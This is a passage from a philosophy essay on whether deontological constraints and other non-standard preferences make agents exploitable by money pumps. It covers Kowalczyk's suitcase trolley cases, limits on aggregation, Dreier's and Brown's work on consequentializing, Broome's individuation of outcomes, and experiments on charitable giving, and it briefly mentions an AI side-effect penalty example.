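The agent could adopt a further rule against paying others to do what it may not do itself. Jewish law, for example, generally forbids asking a non-Jew to do work on the Sabbath that a Jew may not do. A contractor who knows the agent has such a rule has no reason to make his offer. But if the stranglers were coming anyway, the rule leads to two deaths instead of one.

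The scope of the further rule is also hard to set. If it covers only open payments for killing, the contractor can work through a company that doesn't explain how it gets results. If it forbids any act that might lead to a killing, the agent can hardly do anything, and a blackmailer can steer it by announcing which of its acts would make him kill someone. The agent might instead refuse any deal that exploits the fact that it has the rule. It would then have to recognise exploitation, much as Bentham had to recognise a mugging, and an adversary who understood its test could design deals that pass it.

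A rule may also help an agent more than it hurts. An agent that never says what it doesn't believe will sometimes have to do without a useful lie, or pay someone else to tell it. But people who ask it careful questions can rely on the answers, so they may offer it business they wouldn't offer others. This benefit varies between rules, since honesty matters in almost every deal, but few people choose their partners by whether they would kill a bystander to save two others.

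### A known refusal to retaliate

Suppose a robber could take $1,000 from a householder and values his own life at $1 million. If he thinks there is a one-in-100 chance that the householder would kill him, his expected loss is $10,000, so he stays away. But if he knows that the householder has an absolute rule against killing, he doesn't have to fear being killed by the householder and can rob him repeatedly.

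The householder can lose as much this way as to a money pump, though this isn't one because the householder hasn't agreed to any trades. How much they lose depends on what else they can do. A rule against killing still allows locks, alarms, calling the police and a good deal of force. The bare-hands agent could use a gun, so a robber who knows its rule exactly should be almost as careful with it as with anyone else.

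A welfare maximiser may not frighten the robber either. It counts his life as heavily as anyone's, so it wouldn't kill him to protect $1,000. Killing him after he has left would make things worse unless it deterred enough other crimes to outweigh his death. The robber should be most afraid of a householder who thinks thieves deserve to suffer whether or not it does any good. That householder also follows a deontological rule, but it is a duty to punish rather than a constraint against harming.

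Gregory Kavka described a similar problem in "Some Paradoxes of Deterrence" (1978). In some situations, intending to retaliate would probably prevent a great harm, but retaliating would do enormous harm and no good. Kavka argued that it could be right to form the intention but wrong to act on it, and that a rational and good person might be unable to form it. Utilitarians have this difficulty as well as deontologists, because both can see that they would have no good reason to retaliate when the time came.

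### Two parents and their buttons

Constraints are agent-relative, which means they give different agents different aims. A constraint against killing, for example, gives each person the aim that he himself does not kill. Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that when agents with such aims all succeed in following them, they can all do worse by their own standards.

Suppose each of two parents can give either a benefit of 1 to their own child or a benefit of 2 to the other parent's child. Each child gets 1 if both parents favour their own, but 2 if both help the other's. Yet each parent does better for their own child by favouring them, whatever the other parent does.

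The same can happen to people who want to minimise their own wrongdoing. Suppose two people will each tell three lies this year, and each can prevent either one of their own lies or two of the other's. If each prevents one of their own, they tell two lies each, whereas they would have told only one each if they had prevented each other's. An ordinary constraint against lying doesn't lead to this outcome so directly, because it forbids lying now rather than requiring people to minimise the number of lies they tell in a lifetime.

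An adversary could profit from aims like the parents'. Suppose he gives each parent a button that takes $2 from the other's child, gives $1 to their own and leaves $1 for him. Both parents press, because pressing makes their own child $1 better off whether or not the other parent presses. Each child ends up $1 poorer, and the adversary gains $2. Two welfare maximisers would not press if they thought the children needed the money more than he did.

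Neither parent could have avoided the loss by declining alone, since a child whose parent doesn't press loses $2 if the other parent does. The parents could have avoided it by agreeing not to press. Two egoists, who are consequentialists in the broad sense, would make the same loss if the money were their own. The danger comes from having different aims, which agents can have without following any rules. Parfit proposed revising common-sense morality so that people in this position should all do what would best achieve everyone's aims.

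### A rule that gives way when everyone benefits

Some constraints have an exception for acts that are in everyone's interest, including the victim's. In *People in Suitcases*, Kowalczyk (2022) argues that this exception leads to losses when the agent makes more than one decision.

Three people, A, B and C, are each trapped in a suitcase. A runaway trolley is heading for two of the suitcases, and the third is on a footbridge above the track. The agent can push a lever to topple the third suitcase onto the track and stop the trolley. Nobody knows who is in which suitcase. Each person has a 1/3 chance of dying if the agent pushes the lever and a 2/3 chance otherwise.

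Pushing is therefore in everyone's interest, though it means killing someone to save the others. On the view Kowalczyk calls ex-ante deontology, the agent should push. The view is attractive because pushing gives everyone a better chance of surviving, whereas Nozick defended constraints on the grounds that a person sacrificed for others gets no greater good in return. But if everyone can see that A is on the bridge, pushing is bad for A, so the constraint applies and the agent should not push.

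In Case One, it is 12:00, and everyone will peek out of their suitcases by 13:00. The trolley reaches the bridge at 13:15. Because the lever is rusty, the agent must start pushing it immediately and keep pushing until the trolley arrives. If the agent stops at 13:00, the person on the bridge will realise what nearly happened and suffer mild trauma.

```
12:00
 ├─ walk away ............... two die, one lives unharmed
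 └─ start pushing
     └─ 13:00, everyone sees who is on the bridge
         ├─ keep pushing .... one dies, two live unharmed
         └─ stop ............ two die, one lives traumatised
```

At 12:00, the agent starts pushing because that is in everyone's interest. At 13:00, it sees who is on the bridge and stops, because pushing is now bad for that person. It is certain to stop, whoever the person turns out to be. The outcome is the same as if it had walked away, except that it has traumatised someone.

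Kowalczyk's example has no exploiter, but we can add one by supposing that the lever's owner charges $20 at 12:00 for its use. The agent pays, starts and then stops. Walking away would have given it a better outcome for free, so the owner is running a true money pump.

An agent that looked ahead would know it was going to stop, so it would walk away at 12:00. Kowalczyk designed Case Two for this agent. The lever now works smoothly, and the agent can push it at 12:00 or wait until 13:00 to decide. If it pushes at 12:00, the two survivors will have to hear the person on the bridge scream for an extra hour, which will mildly traumatise them.

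```
12:00
 ├─ push now ................ one dies, two live traumatised
 └─ wait
     └─ 13:00, everyone sees who is on the bridge
         ├─ push ............ one dies, two live unharmed
         └─ do nothing ...... two die, one lives unharmed
```

The agent knows that it would refuse to push at 13:00, so if it waits, each person has a 2/3 chance of dying. If it pushes now, each has a 1/3 chance of dying and a 2/3 chance of a mild trauma, which is better for everyone. So it pushes now. This avoids learning who is in which suitcase, but it traumatises the two survivors, whom the agent could have spared by waiting and pushing later.

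The lever's owner could charge for pushing at 12:00 and let people push for free at 13:00, and the agent would pay for the early push. This is not quite a money pump, because the agent can't rely on its later self. If it declined the early push, it would refuse the late one, and two people would die.

The agent might instead carry out at 13:00 whatever plan was in everyone's interest at 12:00. Judith Thomson defended a view like this in 1990, and it avoids the losses in both cases. Kowalczyk objects that it makes the distant past matter too much. Suppose the agent foresaw in 1990 that it would find these three people in these positions in 2020. It must push if it foresaw everything except who would be on the bridge, but it must not push if it foresaw that too, because then pushing was never in everyone's interest. It is hard to believe that A's life should depend on whether the agent foresaw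 this detail 30 years earlier.

An agent with a strict rule against toppling anyone has no trouble in either case, because it never pushes. Kowalczyk's argument against the strict rule needs the further premise that when a choice affects only one person, the agent should do what gives that person the best prospects.

In the Timer Case, a second track has its own trolley, and the suitcases around it contain only sand. A timer can move people from their suitcases to the corresponding ones around the second track. Moving anyone topples the suitcase on the second bridge, which stops the second trolley. So anyone the timer moves dies only if they were on the bridge, a 1/3 chance, while anyone who stays dies if they were on the track, a 2/3 chance. The agent has four opportunities to stop the timer.

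| Agent stops the timer | Who moves | Chance of death |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Nobody | 2/3 each, and the survivor is traumatised |
| 12:30 | A, B and C | 1/3 each |
| 13:00 | A and B | 1/3 for A and B, 2/3 for C |
| 13:30 | A | 1/3 for A, 2/3 for B and C |
| Never | Nobody | 2/3 each |

At 13:30, stopping the timer helps A and affects nobody else, so by the premise the agent should stop it. At 13:00, the agent can foresee this, so its choice affects only B, and it should stop the timer for B's sake. By the same reasoning, at 12:30 it should stop the timer for C's sake. At 12:00, the agent therefore expects that unless it acts now, it will move all three people at 12:30. That would be like pushing the lever in the original case, which its strict rule forbids. So it stops the timer immediately and traumatises the survivor, who would have been better off if the agent had never touched it.

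The agent can escape by rejecting the premise and refusing to move even A alone. Kowalczyk thinks this would be a kind of causal fetishism. An agent that refuses to kill A to save B and C can say it cares about A, but it can't say so when refusing doubles A's risk of death and helps nobody. This is a serious moral objection, but it doesn't show that the agent is exploitable, because a fully strict agent would let the timer run and lose nothing by its own standards.

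Exceptions to a constraint can cause trouble even when the agent knows exactly what will happen. Suppose A, B and C take turns on the bridge, and then A briefly returns. The agent may push whoever is on the bridge during the first three turns, but only if that saves someone and makes nobody worse off.

If the agent waits for A to return, B and C die. Pushing during C's turn would be better, because it saves B and hurts nobody who would otherwise live. Walking away during C's turn lets A and B die, but the agent prefers it to pushing because it doesn't kill C. Pushing during B's turn is better still, because it saves A. By the same reasoning, the agent prefers walking away during B's turn to that, pushing during A's first turn to walking away during B's, and walking away during A's first turn to pushing then. But walking away during A's first turn traumatises A and still lets B and C die,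 so waiting for A to return is better. The agent's preferences therefore form a loop, and an exploiter could charge it for each step, as the dean charged the professor.

### Small steps

A rule can also produce a loop if it applies only to harms that are large enough to notice. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, gives the example of a lawn that people cross to save time. One more crossing never makes a visible difference, but many crossings spoil the lawn. Suppose a walker cares more about the lawn's appearance than about any amount of time. He prefers one crossing to none, two to one, and so on, because each extra crossing saves time without visibly changing the lawn. But he prefers no crossings to a hundred. A groundsman could sell him a hundred crossings, one at a time, and then charge him for new turf.

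Many deontologists also limit how far small harms can add up. They would cure a million people of paralysis rather than save one life, but wouldn't let one person die to cure any number of headaches. Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* restates Joe Horton's 2020 argument against this view.

The agent walks down a corridor with a huge number of rooms, N, on each side. At each pair of rooms, it can press a button that cures the headache of the person on the left and gives the person on the right one ticket in a lottery with N tickets. At the end, someone draws a ticket, and its holder, if there is one, dies. Each press therefore adds a 1/N risk to someone's life. People accept such risks when they drive to buy someone an aspirin, so it seems the agent should press. But if it presses every button, it cures N headaches and one person certainly dies, a trade it would have refused if offered it all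 at once. If the corridor's owner charged a penny a press and the agent considered each button separately, the owner would have a true money pump.

Wu shows that the problem doesn't depend on risk. Suppose an agent would save 20 arms rather than one life, and 20 fingers rather than one arm, but would save a life rather than any number of fingers. It knows it will face three choices, each affecting different people.

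| Day | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life |

The agent considers each day separately and saves the second group every time, for a total of 1 life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. It would have saved twice as many of each by saving the first group every time. An adversary who wanted to do as much damage as possible could use such a sequence to make the agent save half as much as it could have.

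Wu nevertheless defends limits on aggregation. Horton assumes that an agent should treat each choice in a sequence as it would treat the same choice on its own, and that the sequence should lead to an outcome the agent would choose all at once. Wu thinks these assumptions create problems for many other views. Suppose someone can't rank coffee against tea, even when one of them comes with an extra dollar. On Monday, she may choose tea over coffee and a dollar. On Tuesday, she may choose coffee over tea and a dollar. She ends up with one of each, when she could have had one of each and $2.

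### Paying to change one's later self

An agent may also pay to change what it will be able or willing to do later. The constrained agent's rule against strangling people doesn't forbid taking a pill that would remove the rule. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent will some day need to strangle one person to save two. The pill would then save 1/100 of a life on average, worth $500 at the clinics' rate, so the agent should be willing to pay up to $500 for it. The seller can sell the agent only one pill, because afterwards the agent is a pure welfare maximiser and has no use for another. A designer who wanted the rule to last would have to make it cover changes to the agent itself.

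Stuart Armstrong described a stranger case in 2020, in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*. Designers have proposed penalising AI systems for side effects, so that the systems don't change the world more than their task requires. One proposal compares each step with what would have happened if the system had done nothing at that step. This works like a soft constraint, with an inaction baseline that is updated at each step.

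In Armstrong's example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button. It gets no reward for reaching a red button, but it is penalized whenever a step changes how well it could have pursued the red one. Suppose a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay, and reaching the red button would be worth 1. The red button is then worth about 0.48 from seven squares away and 0.73 from three. Walking from seven squares away to three adds about 0.25 in penalties, and walking back adds another 0.25.

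The robot can reach the blue button in 8 steps by passing within three squares of the red button, or in 46 steps by staying at least seven squares away from it. Armstrong also lets the robot block itself from moving south, towards the red button, for a certain number of turns. It takes one penalty for doing this and can then walk straight to the blue button without further penalties. With suitable numbers, this scores better than either route.

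Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would pay to restrict its later choices, and warns that the environment can then extract reward from it for nothing. The robot is an odd example because it pays to stop itself from going to the red button, which it would never have done anyway. It gets a higher score by buying the block than by declining, so this isn't a money pump in the strict sense. But the block has value to it only because of how the designers wrote the penalty. A reply to the essay adds that designers may sometimes welcome this behaviour, if it leads a system to gain a narrow ability instead of general power.

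### Looking ahead and deciding once

An agent that knows what is coming may be able to avoid most of these schemes, but Rabinowicz shows that foresight does not protect the professor if the dean is persistent. Without that persistence, the professor would foresee that he would accept the dean's third offer if he accepted the second, so he would take contract C for $20 and stop there.

Suppose the dean will visit three times. If the professor refuses an offer, the dean repeats it on the next visit. The result depends only on how many times the professor swaps.

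| Swaps | The professor ends up with |
|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| 1 | C, less $20 |
| 2 | B, less $40 |
| 3 | A, less $60 |

The professor prefers each result to the one above it. He will accept the offer on the last visit because no more offers will follow. On the second visit, he knows he will accept the last offer whatever he does now, so accepting adds one more swap, which he prefers. The same reasoning applies on the first visit. He therefore pays $60 to keep contract A, even though he foresees every step.

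He could save the money by making one decision about all three visits. He would then choose among the four results in the table, and he wouldn't choose A less $60 when he could have A. Rabinowicz (2014) argues in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* that this holds generally. If an agent is competent at logic and mathematics, and prefers being better off to being worse off, others who know no more than it does can exploit it only if it decides issues separately. Rabinowicz concludes that coherent preferences are a safeguard for agents who can't or don't want to decide everything at once.

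Isaac Levi objected that the professor never turns down a better option. On the first visit, the professor can only predict his later answers, so he can't choose to refuse all three offers. Levi thought the $60 was a kind of tax on the professor's preferences and didn't show them to be irrational. Rabinowicz replied that we can suppose the professor could settle all three answers on the first visit but doesn't. He accepted, though, that planning far ahead can be inconvenient and that people may lack the self-control to carry out such plans.

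An agent that can't rank some of its options can protect itself with a less demanding policy of never following a plan that was worse than another it could have chosen at the start. The tea drinker may still choose tea on Monday, but on Tuesday she must take the tea and the dollar. Otherwise she would end up with one tea and one coffee when she could have had the same drinks and $2. The policy requires her to remember what she turned down, but not to decide whether she likes tea or coffee better.

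Deciding once also protects the walker from the groundsman and the agent in the corridor from its owner. In Wu's example, an agent that planned the whole week would save the first group each day. Only this agent is safe from an adversary who arranges the choices, but Horton objects that its choice on Monday would then depend on whether it expected to live until Wednesday. Wu replies that this seems absurd only if we assume that the agent should consider each day by itself. Wu adds that a defender of limited aggregation has to choose between planning the week and considering each day by itself.

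An ex-ante deontologist can avoid the loss by deciding at 12:00 to go through with the push, but at 13:00 it would then have to kill a person it can see, against that person's interest. This overrides the constraint in exactly the sort of case for which deontologists want one. The tea drinker's policy doesn't help, because it relies on an agent valuing a plan by what it would think of each possible outcome. The ex-ante deontologist prefers at 12:00 to push, even though it would prefer to stop no matter who turned out to be on the bridge. A strict rule avoids both the trauma and the reversal, but an agent that follows it lets two people die when it could have limited the deaths to one.

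Planning doesn't help the constrained agent against the contractor or the robber. The agent already knows that paying the contractor is its best permitted option, and the robber is relying on a rule that the agent would follow under any plan. The parents could each plan perfectly and still press their buttons, because they would have to decide together to avoid it. A better plan wouldn't help Armstrong's robot either. Its penalty depends on what it could do, not on what it plans to do, so it would pay for the block even if it were certain never to approach the red button.

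## The case that the labels settle nothing

An agent with a rule against strangling people can also be described as one that picks the best outcome and counts its own stranglings as bad. The second description fits the definition of a consequentialist agent, even though the agent doesn't simply add up everyone's welfare. Under either description, it accepts and refuses the same offers and loses to the same adversaries, so the label doesn't tell us how easy the agent is to exploit.

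### Dreier's recipe

In 1993, James Dreier gave a method for this kind of redescription, which philosophers call consequentializing a theory. The method treats the features of an act that the moral theory considers relevant as part of the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, it gets lexical priority, so that nothing else can outweigh a broken promise.

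The recipe requires a broad definition of "outcome". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, philosophers now usually take an act's outcome to include everything that would be the case if the agent did it. That includes the act itself as well as its effects.

To apply the recipe to the bare-hands rule, describe each outcome by two numbers: k, the number of people the agent strangles, and W, total welfare. An outcome with a smaller k always ranks above one with a larger k, and W decides between outcomes with the same k. If the agent strangles the bystander to stop the two men, k is 1 and one person dies. If it does nothing, k is 0 and two people die. Doing nothing ranks higher, so an agent that maximises on this ranking refuses, as the rule requires. It also turns down the rich man's $1 million and pays the contractor. (A milder penalty for strangling would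 produce a different agent, which would sometimes break the rule.)

Because k counts only this agent's killings, the ranking is agent-relative, unlike Nozick's utilitarianism of rights. According to the encyclopedia, consequentializers defend such rankings by arguing that agents have a special responsibility for their own acts.

Even this ranking doesn't quite match the rule. Suppose the agent knows that unless it strangles one person today, it will strangle two tomorrow. Strangling today makes k smaller, but the rule forbids it. To match the rule, the ranking has to give special weight to what the agent does now, so it must change from day to day. In the LessWrong discussion *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function*, one commenter objected that an absolute rule therefore has no stable utility function. Another replied that a permanent penalty would work if the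 agent could be certain of never breaking the rule.

An adversary could profit from an agent whose ranking changes. On Monday, a hypnotist offers to make the agent strangle one person on Tuesday, which would save two others, for $20. On Monday the agent ranks a strangling on Tuesday as no worse than any other death, so it pays. By Tuesday its ranking has changed, and it pays him another $20 to lift the hypnosis. It is back where it started, with $40 less. An agent that foresaw the second payment would not make the first, but the recipe alone doesn't give the agent foresight.

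Portmore claimed in 2007 that every remotely plausible nonconsequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts about which acts are right and wrong. The encyclopedia describes a procedure, named after the philosopher Philippa Foot, for building one by ranking the outcome of every permissible act above the outcomes of all impermissible alternatives. If a theory tells people to obey the Ten Commandments, for example, an outcome in which the agent breaks none of them ranks above one in which the agent breaks any.

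The translation also works in the other direction. A welfare maximiser follows a single rule, which is to always do the act that produces the most welfare. The encyclopedia shows how to turn utilitarianism into a kind of Kantianism, the view that right acts are those that show proper respect for humanity, if we assume that an act shows such respect exactly when it produces the most happiness. Few Kantians would accept this assumption, but an agent that did would behave just like a utilitarian.

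### A utility function for any policy

Foot's procedure never uses the fact that the original theory is plausible, or even that it is a moral theory. Suppose an outcome is the agent's whole history, including every offer it receives and everything it does. Take any policy at all, and define a utility function over histories h:

u(h) = 1 if every choice in h is the one the policy prescribes,
u(h) = 0 otherwise.

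An agent with this function gets 1 by following the policy and 0 by departing from it, so following the policy maximises its utility, whatever the policy is. This is also true under risk, because the agent always knows whether it is following the policy, even when it can't predict the results. But after a single mistake, every later history is worth 0, so the agent has no reason to go back to the policy. Subtracting 1 for each mistake instead would fix this.

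The professor who pays the dean $20 for each change of contract is maximising utility throughout. The history in which he swaps three times and ends up with contract A and $60 less has a utility of 1, and the history in which he keeps contract A and his money has a utility of 0.

The earlier point that no utility function can represent his preferences assumed that the outcomes were the contracts, so that A had to have a single number. If outcomes are histories, having contract A before the swaps and having it after them are different outcomes. Each can have its own number, so his preferences no longer form a cycle.

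A commenter in the LessWrong discussion called a function like this "as true as it is irrelevant". We can write it down only if we already know the policy, so it can't help us predict what the professor will do tomorrow. We could write the same kind of function for a professor who throws the dean out.

### The dean still has the money

Redescribing the professor doesn't get him his $60 back. To see why, suppose an agent with policy P meets an adversary who uses strategy s. Let m(P, s) be the money the agent has at the end, and m₀ the money it would have had if the adversary had stayed away. Its exposure in money is then the largest value, over all the strategies the adversary could use, of

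m₀ − m(P, s).

This expression contains no utility function, so two agents with the same policy have the same exposure, whether we count money, lives, or anything else an outsider can measure.

Only the measure that uses the agent's own utility depends on how we describe the agent. The function just defined gives the professor a utility of 1 whether or not the dean visits, so his loss is always zero. The professor is therefore completely safe from exploitation by that measure, even though the dean can take all his money.

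Suppose three professors each pay the dean $60 for three swaps that return them to contract A, where they started. The first has the looping preferences and would rather have contract A with the $60 than without it. The second promised his father never to refuse a dean. The third enjoys haggling and thinks the entertainment is worth $60. The dean earns the same from each, but only the first has lost by his own standards, because the second kept his promise and the third enjoyed the haggling.

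We could tell the professors apart by making them other offers. If the dean's secretary offered to cancel all three visits for $50, the haggler would refuse, whereas the professor with looping preferences should accept if he compares the final results. So the three have different policies, even though they respond identically to the dean's original offers. Their behaviour in other situations gives us a reason to describe their utilities differently.

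The argument applies to blackmail too. A man who wants his enemy strangled gets nothing from an agent that refuses, whether it refuses because of a rule or because it ranks outcomes by k. The Mugger could have exploited anyone who followed Bentham's policy of paying whenever p × H was greater than C, including a deontologist who thought it was his duty to follow it.

Some labels are still useful. A blackmailer who learns that someone is a classical utilitarian knows a good deal about their policy. He learns much less from the label "consequentialist", and nothing if outcomes can include whatever the speaker likes.

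A shared ranking of outcomes doesn't guarantee a shared policy either. In an example Frank Jackson gave in 2014, wonderful things will happen if he raises both arms, acceptable things if he raises neither or only his right, and dreadful things if he raises only his left. He is free to raise either arm, but he knows that if he raises his left, he won't in fact raise his right. Philosophers who rank these outcomes identically disagree about whether he should raise his left arm. Some think he shouldn't, because the result would be dreadful. Others think he should, because raising it is part of the best thing he could do. Bentham's two theories differed in much the same way, and the Mugger needed a different scheme for each.

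### Theories that resist the recipe

If outcomes can't include just anything, some theories have no consequentialist counterpart. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, identified which ones. He treated an outcome as a complete possible world and a choice as a set of worlds from which an agent must pick. A theory states which worlds in each set are right to pick. Brown counted it as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of worlds on which the right choices are always the best ones available. He proved that a theory passes this test if and only if it meets three conditions:

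- **Agent neutrality:** the right choices from a given set of worlds are the same whoever is choosing.
- **No moral dilemmas:** in every set, at least one choice is right.
- **Dominance:** if x is right and y is wrong in one set, then y is wrong in every set that also contains x.

Suppose that between any two contracts, only the one the professor prefers is right. Between A and B, A is right and B is wrong, so by dominance B is wrong whenever A is available. Likewise, C is wrong whenever B is available, and A is wrong whenever C is available. When all three contracts are available, every choice is therefore wrong, and he has a moral dilemma. He can escape it only by giving up dominance.

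Each condition raises the question of whether an agent that violates it is open to a money pump.

The bare-hands rule violates **agent neutrality**. If you and I both follow it, I should choose a world in which you strangle someone over one in which I do, and you should choose the reverse. Brown considered giving each agent its own ranking, but found that many different sets of rankings would then fit the same theory equally well. He concluded that such a theory has no single good that everyone ought to maximise. On the broader definition, an agent can still be consequentialist without a shared good.

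It also doesn't make an agent vulnerable to money pumps, because each agent's own ranking can be consistent. An adversary could still profit from two such agents together, as with the two parents and their buttons, but neither would be money-pumped individually.

A theory with several absolute prohibitions may create moral dilemmas, in which every choice is wrong. The bare-hands agent never faces one, because it can always refrain from using its hands. But suppose an agent must never break a promise, and two conspirators each get it to promise to be in a different city at noon. It must then break one promise, and it will pay a lot for one of them to release it. This scheme is closer to fraud than to a money pump, because it works only if the agent doesn't know that the promises conflict when it makes them.

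Martin Peterson suggested in 2010 that consequentialists could represent dilemmas by ranking outcomes in a loop. If A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A, then every option is worse than some other, so every option is wrong. Brown's test excludes loops, and an agent that traded according to this ranking would be in the professor's position. But a dilemma doesn't force an agent to trade that way. If all its options are wrong and it simply picks one and refuses to pay for any other, nobody can pump it. The theory doesn't determine whether the agent will trade or keep its first pick, so we have to look at its policy.

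When a ranking has gaps, there may be no option at least as good as all the others. Brown thought this needn't create a dilemma, because an option counts as one of the best as long as nothing is better. If he promises to show a visitor an unsurpassed British sight and takes her to Salisbury Cathedral, she can't complain merely because the cathedral and Stonehenge can't be compared. But an agent who chooses this way has the tea drinker's problem and may give up something good in two steps, each of which seems fine.

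**Dominance.** Brown's main example is a satisficing theory, which lets an agent settle for something good enough. On his version, a choice is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative.

| Well-being in the available worlds | Minimum for a right choice | Right choices |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 120 | 96 | 100 and 120 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100 and 80 |

When a world worth 120 is available, choosing one worth 100 is right and choosing one worth 80 is wrong. By dominance, choosing the world worth 80 should then be wrong whenever the one worth 100 is available. But choosing 80 is right when the best available world is worth 100, so no single ranking of the worlds can produce both results.

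This failure does open a money pump. Suppose an agent satisfices its own wealth in the same way, has $120, and accepts any trade it is permitted to accept. A trader offers it $100 for its $120, then $80 for the $100, then $64 for the $80. Each offer is at least 0.8 times what the agent has, so it accepts them all and loses $56. After ten trades at 0.8 times its holdings, it would have about a tenth of its money left. It could protect itself by comparing each offer with the original $120, because it would then refuse anything below $96.

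Another of Brown's examples is Theodore Sider's self-other utilitarianism, on which an act is right if it is best for everyone in total, or best for everyone except the agent. The theory allows people to sacrifice themselves even when this does less good overall. Suppose the agent and a neighbour have one blanket each and benefit equally from them. If a vandal asks the agent to burn its own blanket, the agent may do so, because the neighbour is no worse off. If the vandal then asks the agent to take the neighbour's blanket, the agent may do that too, because the two of them have one blanket between them either way.

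The agent ends up with a blanket and the neighbour with none. If the vandal had asked the agent at the start to burn the neighbour's blanket, the theory would have forbidden it, because that outcome is worse both in total and for the neighbour. The vandal got the same result by asking in two stages.

Brown's last example is a view that involves no comparisons between different people's welfare. On this view, a choice is wrong only if some alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody. An agent is therefore permitted to give up a benefit of 2 to one person for a benefit of 1 to someone else, and then to give that up for a benefit of 1 to the first person. The first person ends up with half the original benefit, and nobody else gains.

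All three agents are safe if they never take an option that they would have had to reject at the start. Brown's conditions concern what is right in separate choices, and agents who choose rightly every time can still take different routes through the same series of choices. So a theory that fails the test may not be exploitable until someone adds a policy for choosing among permissible acts.

The utility function that fits every policy avoids Brown's limits by counting the alternatives as part of the outcome. Taking 80 when 120 was available is then a different outcome from taking 80 when the best option was 100, so the two can have different values. Brown objected to this move that many rankings would again fit equally well. If an outcome can occur only with one set of alternatives, we can't learn from anyone's choices how it compares with outcomes from other sets.

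### When two outcomes are really different

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposed that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

His best-known example is Maurice, who is choosing a holiday. Maurice prefers Rome to climbing in the Alps, because climbing frightens him. He prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers the Alps to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone climbing. These preferences look like a loop, but Maurice replies that staying at home instead of going to Rome is a different option from staying at home instead of climbing, so he has four options and ranks them without a loop.

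If everyone could always make this reply, nobody's preferences could be intransitive. Broome proposes that Maurice may make it only if it is reasonable to care about the difference, and it may well be reasonable to care about being a coward. The professor has no such excuse, because the contract the dean gives back to him has the same title and salary as the one he started with. It is hard to see why anyone should prefer getting it back after three pointless swaps to just keeping it, so we should count it as the same contract and the $60 as a loss.

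Suppose a travel agent tries the dean's trick on Maurice. The agent sells him a trip to the Alps in place of a holiday at home, then swaps it for Rome, and finally offers to let him stay at home for another fee. If Maurice really thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home after giving up the Alps, he will refuse the last offer and go to Rome. The pump stops there because there is a real difference between staying at home now and the holiday he started with. If he accepts the offer, he has paid for a holiday he could have had for nothing, and his talk of cowardice was only an excuse.

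The bare-hands rule probably passes Broome's test. Many people think an agent can reasonably prefer a world where two others commit murder to one where it commits a murder itself, and consequentializers who appeal to special responsibility agree. Others find this preference self-indulgent. The test can't settle their disagreement because it presupposes a view of which preferences are reasonable.

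A money-pump argument was supposed to show that people are irrational by their own standards, without anyone judging what they should want. But on Broome's proposal, we need to know which differences are worth caring about before we can say whether an agent has returned to the option it started with, so the argument relies on a judgement about values. Someone who thinks that no preference is unreasonable in itself can't make that judgement, and so can't object if the professor insists that the swaps matter to him.

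### The shredded envelopes

Experimenters can avoid this problem by fixing the list of outcomes in advance. Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, asked people to decide how much of a sum to give to charity, and varied the probability that the decision would take effect. If it didn't, the charity received a fixed amount.

Let w be the sum, d the donation someone chooses, f the fixed donation, and q the probability that the choice counts. If the person cares only about how much money each side ends up with, their expected utility is

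q × u(w − d, d) + (1 − q) × u(w − f, f).

The second term doesn't contain d, so the choice of d can't affect it. The best d is therefore the one that maximizes u(w − d, d), whether q is 1 per cent or 100 per cent. Chen and Schonger proved that this result doesn't require expected utility theory. It is enough that people never prefer a gamble to another that gives them at least as good a chance of reaching or exceeding every level of their own ranking.

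Someone who puts duty first and considers consequences only to break ties would also give the same amount at every probability. But someone who weighs duty against money should give more when the choice is less likely to count, provided that duty asks for more than they would otherwise give. If the choice has only a 3 in 16 chance of counting, promising another franc costs less than 19 centimes on average, yet the person does their duty by choosing to give it, whether or not the choice takes effect.

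In the Zurich laboratory experiment, most participants had 20 Swiss francs to divide between themselves and Doctors Without Borders. They wrote down their decisions and sealed them in envelopes. The experimenters spun a wheel in front of everyone and shredded the envelopes that didn't count, so that nobody would know what was in them. Each decision had either a 3/16 or a 15/16 chance of counting, and the fixed donation was either nothing or the whole sum.

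People gave an average of 25 per cent when their choice would probably count and 38 per cent when it probably wouldn't. The experimenters could analyse only the 71 envelopes they opened, out of 264 participants' envelopes. The effect of the probability was significant only at the 10 per cent level in their regression, although a comparison of medians was significant at 5 per cent.

In the larger online experiment, 902 people could give some of a 50-cent bonus to the Red Cross. The probability that their choice would count was 100, 66, 33, 5 or 1 per cent. The average donation was 18 per cent of the bonus when the choice was certain to count, and 27 per cent when it had a 1 per cent chance of counting. The effect was significant at the 5 per cent level, but only at the 10 per cent level after the experimenters controlled for things like age and religion. The experimenters saw everyone's choice,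 even when it didn't count, so people may have wanted to impress them.

Chen and Schonger tested other explanations. In the laboratory, donations rose at low probabilities both when the fixed donation was zero (from 28 to 40 per cent) and when it was the whole sum (from 20 to 34 per cent). If people had been aiming for a certain average donation, including the fixed amount, they would have given more in the first case but less in the second. People also didn't seem to think less carefully when their choice was unlikely to matter, since they spent about as long on it.

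The results are modest evidence that many people care about the decision itself as well as about who gets the money. They count against pure consequentialism only because Chen and Schonger defined the outcomes as the two final sums. A sceptic could also count the pleasant feeling of having written down a generous number as an outcome. A donor gets that feeling even if the envelope is shredded, so a consequentialist who wanted it would behave as the participants did. Chen and Schonger represent the mixed motive with a utility function, u(x, d), where x is the payoffs and d is the decision, and the donations are the same whether or not we call d a consequence.

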